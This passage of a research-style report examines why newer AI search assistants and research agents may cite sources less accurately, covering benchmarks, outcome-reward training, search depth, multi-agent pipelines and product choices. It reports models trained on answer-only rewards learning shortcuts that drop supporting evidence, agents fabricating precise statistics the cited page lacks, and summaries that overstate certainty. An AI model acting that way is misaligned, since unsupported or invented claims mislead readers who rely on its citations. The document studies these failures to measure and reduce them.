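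Some benchmarks avoid the problem of changing pages by using stored copies. FutureSearch's *Deep Research Bench Leaderboard Goes Live* describes 91 tasks, each with 10,000 to 100,000 stored web pages. *BrowseComp-Plus* (2025) also uses a fixed collection and lets researchers change the search tool without changing the model. GPT-5 answered 55.9% of its questions correctly with a keyword search and 70.1% with a newer search model. The benchmark can also score citations. Running an older and a newer version of one model through it, each with both search tools, would provide much of the crossed test missing from the published evidence.

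## Training that rewards right answers more than supported ones

When a fair test shows that a new model cites less accurately, its training is one possible cause. Developers train many search models by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a question several times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the model more likely to produce the kinds of attempt that scored well. With an outcome reward, the score depends only on whether the final answer is right.

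### What an outcome reward pays for

The simplest outcome reward compares the model's answer with a reference answer:

Reward = 1 if the answers match, 0 if they don't

Search-R1, a method for training models to use a search engine, rewards right answers more than supported ones, according to *A Comprehensive Survey on Reinforcement Learning-based Agentic Search* (2025). Its reward formula does not take links into account. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) calls this reward the field's default.

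A common training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares several attempts at the same question:

Advantage = (reward − the group's average reward) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose a model makes four attempts at the Bob Marley Museum question:

| Attempt | Answer | Linked page | Reward | Advantage |
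|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1986 | The Gleaner's report | 1 | +1 |
| B | 1986 | Cedella Marley's photographs | 1 | +1 |
| C | 1987 | A travel blog | 0 | −1 |
| D | 1987 | The Gleaner's report | 0 | −1 |

The average reward and the standard deviation are both 0.5. Attempts A and B get the same advantage, so training encourages the link to the photographs as strongly as the link to the report that gives the date.

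The reward for a right answer is the same whether the model cites the better link or the worse one, but careful sourcing usually takes more work. Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining the Evidence*, gave no reward to attempts that exceeded a limit on text or tool use. Suppose, with invented numbers, that careful and quick attempts both find the right answer 80% of the time, but 10% of the careful ones exceed such a limit. The average reward is then 0.90 × 0.80 = 0.72 for careful attempts and 0.80 for quick ones. Training would shift the model towards quick attempts, even though nobody intended that.

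*MedAgent-R1* (Chen, Zhang and Cai, 2026) gives an example of two answers that an outcome reward would score the same. Asked which drugs to start for a 62-year-old man with newly diagnosed diabetes and an earlier heart attack, two versions of a model both gave the right answer, metformin with empagliflozin. The first version ran three searches and cited a source for each of its three supporting claims. The second searched once, cited a guideline for its first claim and filled in the other two from memory, without citations. The second version wrote that empagliflozin had reduced major cardiovascular events by 38% in a trial, but the reduction in those events was 14%, and 38% was the reduction in cardiovascular deaths.

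### Training on answers alone

Chen and colleagues also ran a controlled experiment. They first trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on worked examples that had both a right answer and well-supported claims. They then continued its training on 12,000 medical questions with an outcome reward, and repeated the whole process with a model twice the size:

| Model | Right answers | Claims with no citation or an unsupportive one |
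|---|---|---|
| 7B, before outcome training | 69.6% | 16.5% |
| 7B, after outcome training | 74.6% | 31.8% |
| 14B, before outcome training | 73.5% | 15.2% |
| 14B, after outcome training | 77.8% | 30.5% |

Both models answered more questions correctly, but the share of their claims without proper support roughly doubled. Another version, whose reward also depended on the citations, had no such increase, so the extra training alone didn't cause it. The last column, which is roughly the opposite of citation recall, combines missing citations with bad ones, so it doesn't show whether the links the models did give became less accurate.

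A judge model labeled each claim as supported or unsupported, and two physicians who checked 300 cited claims agreed with its labels 91% of the time. The judge also rated answers on five qualities. During outcome training, the 7B model's average rating rose from 3.42 to 3.65 out of 5 while its rating for factual support fell from 3.25 to 2.82, so a developer who looked only at the average would have missed the decline.

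Zhang and colleagues found a smaller effect in agents that search the open web. They trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model with an outcome reward, and its accuracy on BrowseComp rose from 12.2% to 16.0%. They took questions that every version had solved and divided each into about ten facts that a complete answer should establish. After training, the number of pages the model cited per question fell from 3.8 to 3.5, and the number of facts those pages supported fell from 6.2 to 5.3. The model also established slightly fewer facts, 7.5 instead of 8.0, but that explains only part of the decline, because the share of established facts that the cited pages supported also fell, from about 78% to 71%.

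These differences are modest, and the paper gives no margins of error. But the training records suggest how they arose. As training went on, the agent used its tools less and tended to settle on an answer after checking only the last few conditions in a question. This worked within the text limit used in training. When the researchers doubled the limit, the agent scored 18.9% on BrowseComp, below the 20.5% it had scored before outcome training.

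Outcome training may also help citations before it harms them. He, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Veri-R1*, trained small models to judge claims and list the evidence for each verdict. When the reward had no separate term for the evidence, the quality of the evidence rose for about 40 training steps and then declined. A model learning to search probably gets better at finding both answers and evidence at first, and learns the shortcuts later. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) also reports mixed results. Agents trained on outcomes often reasoned in ways that didn't reflect what they had found, even when their answers were right, but their search queries did match their stated reasons for searching.

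All these experiments used small or medium-sized open models. They show that an outcome reward can weaken sourcing, but not that it has done so in the much larger models behind ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. The companies that train those models may also use more elaborate rewards. Some published systems already score citations during training. *DEEPRUBRIC* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026), for example, gives citations a fifth of the total weight.

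### Answering from memory and citing afterwards

A model that has learned more in training can answer more questions without reading anything. If it must still provide a link, it may choose a page that merely looks suitable. Wallat and colleagues give the example of a question about Germany's capital. A model that already knows the answer might cite a page that says "Berlin has the best night-life", because it contains the word "Berlin".

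The researchers tested for this habit in Command R+, a Cohere model designed to answer from documents. The model answered real Google questions using five retrieved passages each. The researchers then took a short phrase that had carried a citation in the answer, such as "Emperor penguin", added it to the end of another passage and asked the same question again. The added phrase contained no real information, so if the model cited the altered passage, it was probably matching words.

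How often this happened depended on the passage. Command R+ cited the altered passage in 12% of cases when it came from a random document, 57% when the model had considered it relevant but not cited it, and 55% when the model had cited it for something else. The higher figures are harder to interpret because a relevant passage with the right phrase added may look like genuine support. The experiment covered only one model, so it can't show whether models with larger memories do this more.

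Chen and colleagues' experiment gives better evidence that training can make a model rely more on memory. They replaced the retrieved text with text retrieved for other questions, and the 7B model still answered 69% of the questions correctly after outcome training, compared with 61% before it. Some of that gain may reflect a useful ability to ignore irrelevant text, but the gain was larger when the researchers removed the text altogether, with 68% correct after outcome training and 58% before. Both versions started from the same original model, so the difference came from their later training, not from one version starting with more facts.

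Direct evidence on how a model's existing knowledge affects its citations is less clear. Buchmann and Gurevych expected models to cite less well when the relevant material had probably been in their training text, because they would rely less on the documents they were given. On two sets of questions, the effect varied by model. On a third, MuSiQue, which requires several steps of reasoning, models cited better when they had probably seen the material before. It is plausible that knowing more from training lowers a model's citation accuracy, but this remains an inference.

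Models can also give right answers with wrong sources when memory isn't the main cause. *CiteVQA* tested 20 models on 1,897 questions about PDF documents and required them to mark the exact region of the page that supported each answer. Its main measure, strict attributed accuracy, counts a response only if the answer is right and the marked evidence is good enough. GPT-5.4 averaged 87.1 out of 100 for its answers but 59.0% for strict attributed accuracy. For Qwen3.6-Plus, the figures were 85.9 and 17.5%.

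Slightly misplaced boxes caused at most 5% of these failures. Memory probably doesn't explain most of them either, because the researchers had removed every question that one large model, Qwen3-VL-235B, could answer without the documents. Other models might still have known some of the remaining answers. Many models apparently found the answer in a document and then pointed to the wrong place. A follow-up, *Evidence Attribution in Visual Document Understanding without Coordinates or Region Labels* (2026), measures this problem directly as the share of correct answers that lack appropriate evidence.

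### Why multi-step answers lose a source

Buchmann and Gurevych tested 18 models and separated citation failure, where the answer is right but the evidence is incomplete, from response failure, where the answer is wrong. Their results therefore also show which sources the models tend to leave out when they answer correctly.

When one document was enough, almost every model with at least 3 billion parameters cited it more than 95% of the time. Questions that needed several documents were harder for all of them. The models usually cited some documents, but too few, and most often left out those from the early steps.

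In the question about the coup in the capital of the Democratic Republic of Congo, the earlier document identifies the capital as Kinshasa, but only the last document contains the answer, "28 March 2004". Once the model has worked out which city the question means, it can give the date and cite only the last document. A reader who opens that document learns that there was a coup in Kinshasa, but not that Kinshasa is the capital.

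When one document contains the exact answer, models may be less likely to cite the others that support it. Most models cited more of the evidence when they had to calculate the time between two events, so that neither document contained the answer, than when one of the two documents stated it outright. The absence of the answer's wording from a document isn't enough to explain why models fail to cite it. On yes-or-no questions, where the answer never appears in the document as such, most models still cited the right document nearly every time.

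The experiment shows where citations fail, but it can't show what in the models' training caused the failures, because it varied the questions and not the training. An outcome reward, which depends only on the final answer, wouldn't correct the problem. The answer "28 March 2004" earns full reward whether or not the model cites the page about Kinshasa. If a new version attempts more multi-step questions, it could therefore leave more sources uncited even while its answers improve.

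### Preferences, forgetting and pressure to answer

Developers also have people compare answers, then train models to give the kind people prefer. Chen and colleagues mention two early web-browsing systems, WebGPT and GopherCite, that were trained this way. If the people comparing answers don't open the links, they could prefer a fluent answer with many links to a plainer one with a few accurate links. Liu and colleagues' 2023 audit gives some reason for concern, since people rated the search engines with less accurate citations as more useful. But that is a correlation across only four engines, and the ratings weren't used to train anything, so it is an inference that preference training would make citations less accurate. Researchers could test this by training two copies of a model, one on the preferences of people who check the links and one on the preferences of people who don't.

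A second possibility is that later training erodes skills learned earlier, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Chen and colleagues observed such a loss in a controlled experiment. Their first stage taught the 7B model to support its claims, but the outcome stage undid this. Afterward, 31.8% of its claims lacked proper support, compared with 17.7% for the original Qwen model using ordinary retrieval. But a reward that included citations prevented the loss, so the model seems to have learned a shortcut that earned reward, rather than simply forgetting how to support its claims.

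It is only an inference that training on something unrelated, such as programming, would also weaken citations. A study by He and colleagues offers a weak test of whether further training does harm in general. They trained a small Qwen model to imitate GPT-4o's worked examples of checking claims. The quality of the Qwen model's evidence fell slightly on two of five test sets and rose slightly on the other three, so there was no general decline. However, that training was for the same task, and unrelated training could have a different effect.

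Pressure to answer is the third proposed cause. Under the simple outcome reward, declining to answer earns nothing and a wrong answer costs nothing. A model with probability *p* of guessing correctly therefore earns *p* on average by guessing and zero by declining, so guessing always pays. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) describes a reward that gives declining a value of its own, *r*:

Answering pays only if *p* > *r*

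If the reward for declining to answer, *r*, is, say, 0.3, a model with a 20% chance of being right would do better to decline. Without that reward, training can teach a model to answer even when its searches have found nothing, and any link it then adds is unlikely to support the claim.

That pressure follows from the arithmetic, but its effect on citations is an inference. He and colleagues found that models with 7 or 8 billion parameters were less likely than 3-billion-parameter models from the same families to recognise when a claim had too little evidence. This is a correlation with model size and doesn't show the effect of outcome training. When the researchers rewarded a small Qwen model for correctly replying "not enough info", its success on such claims in one test set rose from 42% to 67%. Sourcing can also improve while refusals fall, as it did for most assistants between the BBC's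 two rounds of news questions, when refusals fell from 13 to one.

### When better models cite better

A stronger model may also read more carefully, which should improve its citations. Across the models and tasks that Buchmann and Gurevych tested, better answers came with more complete citations, with a correlation of 0.745. Part of this correlation may arise because some tasks are easier both to answer and to cite sources for. But a similar pattern appeared within the Qwen3 family on a single task, MuSiQue. On the questions that each model answered correctly, the 1.7-billion-parameter version cited 41% of the necessary documents and the 32-billion-parameter version cited 76%.

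However, Llama 3.3 70B did worse on this task than Llama 3.1 8B, an older and much smaller model. It cited 49% of the necessary documents, compared with 54% for the 8B model, and answered fewer of the questions correctly.

*CiteVQA* allows some comparisons between older and newer models from the same company:

| Older and newer model | Answer score out of 100 | Strict attributed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
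| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.2 → 86.1 | 47.0% → 76.0% |
| GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 | 71.5 → 87.1 | 33.7% → 59.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B and Qwen3.5-397B | 72.3 → 76.5 | 22.5% → 18.3% |

The newer Gemini and GPT models improved in both answers and attribution, with larger gains in attribution. Only the newer Qwen model gave better answers with worse attribution, and it differs from the older one in size and design as well as age.

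Finding the right evidence also seems to help models answer correctly. In a controlled test, *CiteVQA* gave four Qwen models only the pages that contained the evidence, instead of the whole document, and their answer scores rose by 2 to 5 points. Training a model to locate evidence could therefore improve both its answers and its citations. The exact-match reward may not even be the best way to get right answers. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* compared it with two rewards that gave partial credit, and the model trained on exact matches gave the fewest exactly matching answers.

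### From experiments to released models

Of the drops seen in released products, the one in Google's AI Overviews most resembles these experiments. After the change to Gemini 3, right answers became more common and full support less common. Chen and colleagues produced the same combination by further training their models with an outcome reward. But a new search system or leaked test questions could also produce it, and Oumi had no access to Gemini's training. The resemblance makes outcome training a plausible cause, but it isn't evidence that Google's training caused the drop.

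In Onweller and colleagues' audit, GPT-5.4's citations supported their claims less often than GPT-5.2's, but in *CiteVQA* GPT-5.4 was much better at identifying its evidence. *CiteVQA* supplied the documents and asked one question at a time, whereas the audit had the models search the web and write reports. If GPT-5.4 had become worse in general at connecting answers with evidence, it would probably have done worse in both. The decline in the audit may therefore have more to do with searching or with writing long reports, unless it was chance.

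Claude Opus 4.6 had the largest drop in that audit, but the audit compared finished models and couldn't separate the effects of their training stages. Chen and colleagues found that a model trained with the Search-R1 method left 25.2% of its claims without proper support, compared with 17.7% for the original Qwen model. That fits the explanation, but the Search-R1 model was trained on general questions and tested on medical ones, so the unfamiliar subject may also have contributed.

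Outsiders can rarely check the rewards. According to *Autonomous Research Agents*, developers who release a research agent typically publish the model and its training data, but not a version of the reward that others could run. A company could find out whether a stage of training made its own model's citations worse by testing the copies it saved before and after that stage. Outsiders could at least repeat Chen and colleagues' replacement test by giving irrelevant documents to an older and a newer model. If the newer model still answered more questions correctly, that would mean it could answer more of them from memory. The next step would be to check whether its citations are worse on those same questions.

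## Longer searches, longer contexts and several agents

A newer version may also cite less accurately because it searches for longer and reads more before it writes. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, gave far more links than Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the same tasks. Reading more should provide more evidence, but it also creates more chances to misidentify or omit a fact's source. The model may confuse two pages, summarise a page without recording its address, or combine information from several pages in one sentence and link to only one of them.

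### More pages to confuse

Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, measured how often research agents find evidence for a claim but link to the wrong page. The researchers gave six agents 100 tasks, chosen or altered to provoke errors. When a cited page didn't support a claim, they checked whether anything else the agent had retrieved did. They found such mix-ups in about 7% of claims from OpenAI's agent, 11% from Google's and 21% from an open-source Salesforce agent. The rates on ordinary tasks are probably lower.

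The number of pages can't be the only cause, because the Salesforce agent searched more narrowly than the others and still mixed up its sources most often. Zhan and colleagues also found that agents relied mainly on what they had retrieved early and made less use of later material, even when it was more relevant to the question. A longer context has room for those later pages, but the model may still make little use of them.

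Extra pages also add little if they all repeat one source. For *LaunderBench*, Jiao, Liao and Sun (2026) wrote 100 sets of five pages about invented subjects. All five pages in each set ultimately relied on one weak source, such as an anonymous forum post whose writer admitted to guessing. GPT-4o presented that source's claim as established in 72 of the 100 cases, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 never did, so newer models can be much better at avoiding this error. A support score wouldn't catch it, because each page does contain the claim.

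### The search-depth experiment

Onweller and colleagues tested whether more searching weakens citations. They limited how many tool calls (searches and other uses of a tool) GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 could make, and tried seven limits from 2 to 150. They then scored the citations as in their 14-model audit:

| Limit on tool calls | GPT-5.4: relevant pages | GPT-5.4: pages that support the claim | Opus 4.6: relevant pages | Opus 4.6: pages that support the claim |
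|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100.0% | 78.6% | 100.0% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 99.0% | 45.9% | 92.3% | 74.4% |
| 30 | 97.8% | 43.0% | 100.0% | 69.2% |
| 50 | 96.5% | 38.0% | 98.0% | 61.2% |
| 70 | 99.1% | 35.5% | 97.9% | 61.7% |
| 100 | 95.3% | 37.2% | 100.0% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 99.2% | 16.7% | 100.0% | 57.9% |

Support fell by 62 percentage points for GPT-5.4 and 22 for Claude Opus 4.6. The "approximately 42%" drop in the paper's abstract is the average of these two figures, so it is also in percentage points.

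The share of working links and the share of relevant pages never fell below 92%, but neither measure is designed to detect this kind of decline. A model that has read 30 pages about a museum could cite the wrong one every time and still score 100% on both, because each page would open and be on topic.

Onweller and colleagues think the models suffered from information overload. That is plausible, but the reports probably changed too. A model with two tool calls has little to draw on and is likely to make a few simple claims, while one with 150 can attempt comparisons that no single page contains. Some of the drop may therefore come from a harder mix of claims.

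The scoring rules could exaggerate the effect. The judge compared each sentence with one page at a time, so a sentence that correctly combined information from three pages and linked to each could count as three failures. Applying one link to a whole passage also penalises paragraphs that draw on several pages, which are more likely after a long search. A fairer test would have the models establish the same list of facts at every search limit.

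Chance may also have affected individual figures. The percentages are all consistent with fewer than 150 citations per setting, and 78.6% could be as few as 11 out of 14. The overall decline is harder to attribute to chance, because support fell at five of the six steps for both models.

Longer searches probably explain little of the 22.6-point drop between Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 in the main audit, assuming that Opus 4.5 responds to them in the same way as Opus 4.6. The commercial models in that audit made between 73 and 211 tool calls, but it is unclear whether this means per report or in total. If it means per report, Opus 4.6's support fell by less than 4 points over the relevant part of the table, from 70 calls upward. If it means in total, each report probably took fewer than ten calls, and Opus 4.6's support fell by less than 6 points between 2 and 10 calls.

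GPT-5.4 is more sensitive to the number of calls. Its support fell by 33 points between 2 and 10 calls and by 19 points between 70 and 150. If it searched more than GPT-5.2 in the main audit, that alone could account for its 11-point drop, but the published figures don't show how much each model searched.

### Tracing an error to one agent

Many research systems divide the work among several agents, so a fact may pass through two or three summaries before it reaches the report. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* examines this process in Nvidia's AI-Q, MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit, the three highest-ranked open-source systems on the DeepResearch Bench leaderboard in May 2026. In each, a search step collects and summarises web pages, other agents write notes from the results, and a lead agent produces the report. In MS-Agent, another agent drafts the report before the lead agent edits it.

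The tracing starts with a sentence in the final report that its citations don't support. A judge model compares the sentence only with the material that the lead agent received, and asks three questions:

1. Does the material support the sentence? If not, the agent made up at least part of it.
2. Do the supporting passages have citations? If not, the agent relied on unsourced material.
3. Did the agent carry over all the citations it needed? If not, it lost a link.

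If the lead agent passes all three checks, the judge repeats them on the agent that wrote the supporting note. It continues backwards until it finds an error or reaches a web page. On 50 sentences from AI-Q, this method agreed with human annotators 76% of the time about which type of error was present, if any, so the results are approximate.

The researchers also sampled sentences from every stage, including sentences that never reached a report. The first four rows of this table give the share with a mistake:

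| | AI-Q | MS-Agent | TrajectoryKit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries of search results | 62.0% | 0.9% | 14.9% |
| Notes | 70.8% | 46.6% | 50.0% |
| Draft report | No separate stage | 61.6% | No separate stage |
| Lead agent's text | 30.9% | 16.8% | 92.5% |
| Share of final-report errors traced to the lead agent | 84.7% | 52.6% | 100% |

Summarising several pages together seems riskier than summarising them one at a time. AI-Q's summaries covered several pages at once and had by far the most mistakes, while the other two systems summarised single pages. But the systems also used different models for this step, so the number of pages may not explain the whole gap.

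AI-Q's lead agent made fewer mistakes than its note-writing agents, yet most errors in the final reports were traced to it. This is partly because the tracing method works backwards from the report and stops at the first error it finds. If a note contains a made-up figure and the lead agent then drops the link, the method attributes the error only to the lead agent.

About 70% of the errors by AI-Q's lead agent involved citations, most often a sentence that had lost all its links. In TrajectoryKit, 95% of errors were fabrications, typically a precise statistic that the cited page didn't contain. TrajectoryKit ran the same small model at every stage, whereas AI-Q and MS-Agent used stronger models for their lead agents.

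AI-Q's notes had mistakes in 71% of the sampled sentences, but the study traced only 15% of final-report errors to the agents that wrote the notes. The lead agent may have corrected some of the mistakes in the notes, left others out of the report, or masked them with new errors of its own. The study doesn't measure how often later agents correct earlier mistakes.

Later steps can make citations worse. In *Beyond Single-shot Writing* (2026), research agents revised their own reports. OpenAI's agent lost an average of 7 supported claims and 11 citations. When Sonar Deep Research, Perplexity's agent, reflected on its reports, 68% of the new versions had no citations.

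A study that relied more on human review also found that the risk of error is concentrated near the end of a run. Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?*, collected 2,790 runs by agents built on GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Language models proposed possible errors, and experts checked them against the full record of each run. Search steps were common but seldom contained errors. Error rates were much higher in steps where the agent made a decision or wrote the final answer. Even among runs that ended in a right answer, 36.9% contained an error, so a developer who checked only the answers would miss many errors. Gaps in the evidence were the most common fault, but they led to a wrong answer less often than several rarer faults did.

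### One figure on its way to the report

An invented example shows how a figure can change although each summary looks reasonable:

| Stage | Text | What disappears |
|---|---|---|
| Web page A | The museum's manager estimates that about 40,000 people visited in 2019 | Nothing yet |
| Agent's note | The museum gets about 40,000 visitors a year (page A) | The date, and the fact that this is the manager's estimate |
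| Final report | The museum gets 40,000 visitors a year (link to page B) | The word "about" and the correct link |

When a model shortens text, it may drop the date and the qualifier. Kwon (2026), in *Explicit, Not Longer*, tested this with 60 claims, each with a remark about how certain it was. Claude Haiku 4.5 had to compress eight notes into 25 words. When the remark followed the claim in brackets, the model kept both 21% of the time, kept the claim as plain fact 28% of the time, and otherwise dropped the claim. When the remark had its own labelled line, the model kept both 44% of the time. Kwon suggests that models treat a remark in brackets as mere phrasing and a labelled line as content.

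These limits were extreme. In an earlier round with looser limits, the strongest model kept every remark. Kwon expects dates to disappear for the same reason as other qualifiers, but the test only scored whether the claim still appeared as uncertain.

Models can drop a qualifier even when they don't need to shorten the text. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) had five models reword scientific findings and sentences from X-ray reports. Most of the models made statements sound more certain 1.5 to 2 times as often as they made them sound less certain. One report gave lung disease as a possible explanation for what the X-ray showed, but Qwen3 8B presented it as the cause.

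Repeated rewording is closer to what happens in a system with several agents. When Claude Haiku 4.5 reworded the X-ray sentences once, 20% became more certain than the original. After it reworded its own text five times, 40% were more certain. With scientific findings, most of the change came in the first rewording, so an extra agent doesn't always make the distortion worse. Even the larger Claude Opus 4.7 changed the certainty of 56% of scientific findings when it rewrote them as news, compared with 75% for Haiku. GPT-5.4 did no better than the smallest model in its family.

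For one AI-Q report, a note correctly cited Berkshire Hathaway's 1992 letter to shareholders, but the lead agent reworded the statement and left out the link. In another report, the lead agent took figures about central banks' reserves from one World Bank document and cited a different one.

The link can also be wrong before the lead agent sees it. One of AI-Q's notes listed infrastructure as roughly 6–7% of large pension investors' assets and cited an OECD report that didn't support the figure, though the figure did appear on other pages the agent had read. The lead agent copied the figure and the link unchanged, so checking only its work would not have revealed the error.

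MS-Agent loses links in a different way. Its agents label their notes with internal codes, and the lead agent is supposed to replace the codes with web addresses. According to *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, some codes remain in the final report, where they mean nothing to a reader.

A summary can also leave out problems with a source that the agent can detect. When Jiao and colleagues asked GPT-4o directly about their 100 weakly sourced claims, it classified 97 of them correctly. They then passed only its written summary to the next step, and 76 of the 100 answers presented the claim as established. When they attached GPT-4o's classification as a label, that number fell to 3.

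*Self-Optimizing Multi-Agent Systems for Deep Research* (2026) describes a system in which each piece of evidence keeps its identifier while one agent reads, another merges the findings and a third writes the report. This preserves the link to the source, but the agents can still drop a date or qualifier from the text beside it.

### Reading too little

An agent can also misreport a source because it has read too little of it. In its summary for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, Anthropic describes expert tests of whether the model could help develop new chemical or biological weapons. The experts found that it "sometimes misrepresented the scientific literature by relying on paper abstracts". The summary doesn't include how often this happened, and results may differ for ordinary research questions.

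The abstract, a paper's opening summary, is often the only part available for free, and it can sound more confident than the paper itself. Thelwall (2026), in *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, had the model GPT-OSS 120B rate how strongly papers in eight journals stated their main result. In the six journals outside the humanities and social sciences, the claims were weakest in the discussion section, where scientists usually explain the limits of their results. In most of these six journals, the abstract's claims were clearly stronger.

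An assistant that reads only the abstract could therefore repeat a claim without the doubts raised later in the paper. The omission might not lower a support score, because the abstract is part of the cited page and does contain the claim. Thelwall rated the papers with a single model and didn't test assistants' answers, so the study shows a risk but not how often it leads to errors.

*On-Device Deep Research at 4B* reports a controlled test in which a small Qwen model wrote cited reports on 63 topics, using extracts of varying length from each source. When the extracts grew from 400 to 1,500 characters, the share of cited claims that their sources supported rose from 45% to 58%, with most of the gain reached by 800 characters. When the model received the papers that experts had cited on the topic, instead of finding its own, the share rose from 37% to 58%.

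Even 1,500 characters is less than a printed page, so the test doesn't show what happens with long documents. An earlier study, WebCiteS, found that citations got worse when models received full pages instead of selected extracts.

These results are compatible with the search-depth experiment, because reading more of each page is different from opening more pages. If an agent can take in only a fixed amount of text, opening more pages means reading less of each. A new version that searches more widely could then have more sources to mix up and less information about each one.

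## Product decisions about search, sources and display

A company can change how accurately its assistant cites sources without retraining the model. It decides when the assistant searches, which search engine it uses, how much it reads, which model answers and how many links appear. Most of these choices trade the reader's ability to check an answer against speed, cost, readability or coverage:

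| Decision | Possible benefit | Possible cost to the reader | Public documentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search less often | Faster, cheaper answers | No page to check | Anthropic's general criteria for searching |
| Change the search engine | Better coverage of some subjects | The best page may be missing | Named for some products, such as Bing on Microsoft's cloud |
| Read less | Shorter waits, lower costs | Missed evidence | Developer settings, but seldom the limits in apps |
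| Use a smaller model | Shorter waits, lower costs | Less careful reading | Model names for developers, but an app may switch without notice |
| Show fewer links | Cleaner text | Claims without a source | OpenAI's display rules, xAI's switch for links in the text |
| Decline less often | More questions answered | Links attached to guesses | A few rules, such as Gemini's 2025 limits on political questions |

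For the apps most people use, researchers usually have to infer these product decisions from the apps' behaviour. Any of these decisions could have contributed to the drop in how well cited sources support the answers in Google's AI Overviews.

### When to search

*The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results* (Strauss, Yang and colleagues, 2025) analysed about 14,000 logged conversations from LMArena, a website where people compare AI models. Every model had search switched on, but 15.6% of the answers had no recorded visit to a web page. The share was 34% for Google's Gemini, 24% for OpenAI's GPT-4o and 2% for Perplexity's Sonar. OpenAI's logs seem to leave out some visits, so GPT-4o's true share may be lower.

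Those conversations date from March and April 2025, several model generations ago. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (Amani, Lee and colleagues, 2026) provides newer evidence from 171,264 conversations donated by 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek. Searching became more common over time on all four services. The researchers also sent the same 1,000 prompts to a recent model from each company. GPT-5.3 searched for 14% of them, DeepSeek V4 Flash for 58%, Grok 4.3 for 77% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 83%.

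The instructions a company gives its models explain part of such differences. Outsiders have extracted and published the instructions for some of OpenAI's models, and Amani and colleagues swapped the parts about searching between GPT-5.3 and the older o4-mini. With its own instructions, o4-mini searched the web on 634 prompts, but with GPT-5.3's it searched on only 478. A company could cut searches by a quarter by rewriting a few paragraphs. But the model mattered more, since GPT-5.3 searched on only 169 prompts even with o4-mini's instructions.

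Searching didn't always make answers more accurate. The researchers reran the prompts for which each model had chosen to search, this time with search switched off. A judge model's average rating for factual accuracy fell from 3.5 to 2.8 out of 5 for GPT-5.3, but rose slightly for Claude, from 3.3 to 3.4. For some questions, then, a company can save users time by skipping the search without making the answers less accurate, though readers will have no sources to check them against.

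### Which search engine to use

Assistants can search very different parts of the web for the same question. In the donated conversations, Reddit and YouTube dominated ChatGPT's and Grok's results, but neither was among the ten most common sites in Claude's. Differences in users' interests can't fully explain this, because the sites also differed when every model received the same prompts.

*SourceBench* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared the quality of 3,996 pages that 12 systems cited or returned for 100 questions. A judge model rated each page from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, including relevance, accuracy, neutrality, the site's standing and readability. GPT-5's sources had the highest combined score, 89.1 out of 100. The other systems scored between 78.3 and 83.4, with the top five results of an ordinary Google search at 79.9.

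GPT-5 ranked only sixth for relevance, slightly below Google. It seems to have favoured reputable pages over those that answered the question most directly. SourceBench compared pages with the question, not with the claims in the answer, so a high score doesn't mean that a page supports the claim it is cited for.

One of its experiments changed the search tool while keeping the model the same. Jin and colleagues gave two DeepSeek models the search tools Tavily and Gensee:

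| Source quality out of 100 | With Tavily | With Gensee |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek without reasoning | 70.1 | 76.0 |
| DeepSeek with reasoning | 75.8 | 74.1 |

Gensee improved the sources of the simpler model but slightly worsened those of the reasoning model. A company that upgrades its search tool therefore can't assume that every model will benefit.

Jin and colleagues conclude that good search can substitute for reasoning and even outperform it. The evidence that it can outperform reasoning is weak, because the two best combinations were only 0.2 points apart and a simple average of the eight ratings reverses their order. One of the researchers is also affiliated with Gensee.

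### Publishers that block crawlers or sell licences

A good source can be harder to cite than a poor one if its publisher bars AI companies from its site. Publishers use a file called robots.txt to list the crawlers (programs that collect web pages) that should stay away. Crawlers can ignore the file, although most of the companies that run major crawlers say they respect it.

In *Is Misinformation More Open?*, Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao (2025) compared the robots.txt files of reputable news sites and sites known for misinformation. They found that 60.0% of the reputable sites blocked at least one AI crawler, up from 23% in September 2023. Only 9.1% of the misinformation sites did.

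Some of these crawlers only collect text for training, so blocking them doesn't directly affect links. But between 40% and 50% of the reputable sites also blocked ChatGPT-User, which fetches pages when a user asks ChatGPT something, compared with fewer than 5% of the misinformation sites. This blocking is concentrated in news. Only 6.5% of the million most popular websites blocked ChatGPT-User, according to *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025).

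Suppose the Gleaner blocked OpenAI's crawlers. ChatGPT might still correctly state from its training data that the Bob Marley Museum opened in 1986, but it would have to link to another page, such as the travel blog that was inexact about the opening. The citation would then not support the answer, even though a good source existed.

AI companies differ in how they treat a publisher that objects to their use of its content, such as the BBC. In *Revealed*, the British think tank IPPR (2026) found that ChatGPT and Gemini did not use the BBC as a source for any of the news questions, while Google's AI Overviews used it for 52.5% of them and Perplexity for 36%.

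In City AM's *BBC left out of ChatGPT AI news sources*, an OpenAI spokesperson confirms that the BBC is absent from ChatGPT because the company respects the choice of publishers, such as BBC News, that don't want ChatGPT to use their content. The difference between Google's two products probably has a similar cause, because Google lets publishers keep their pages out of Gemini without leaving Google Search. Perplexity's use of the BBC is harder to explain because the BBC blocks its crawlers, as Tobitt (2026) notes in *AI answers cite ‘narrow range’ of top newsbrands led by BBC*, but Perplexity could have found the material in copies on other sites.

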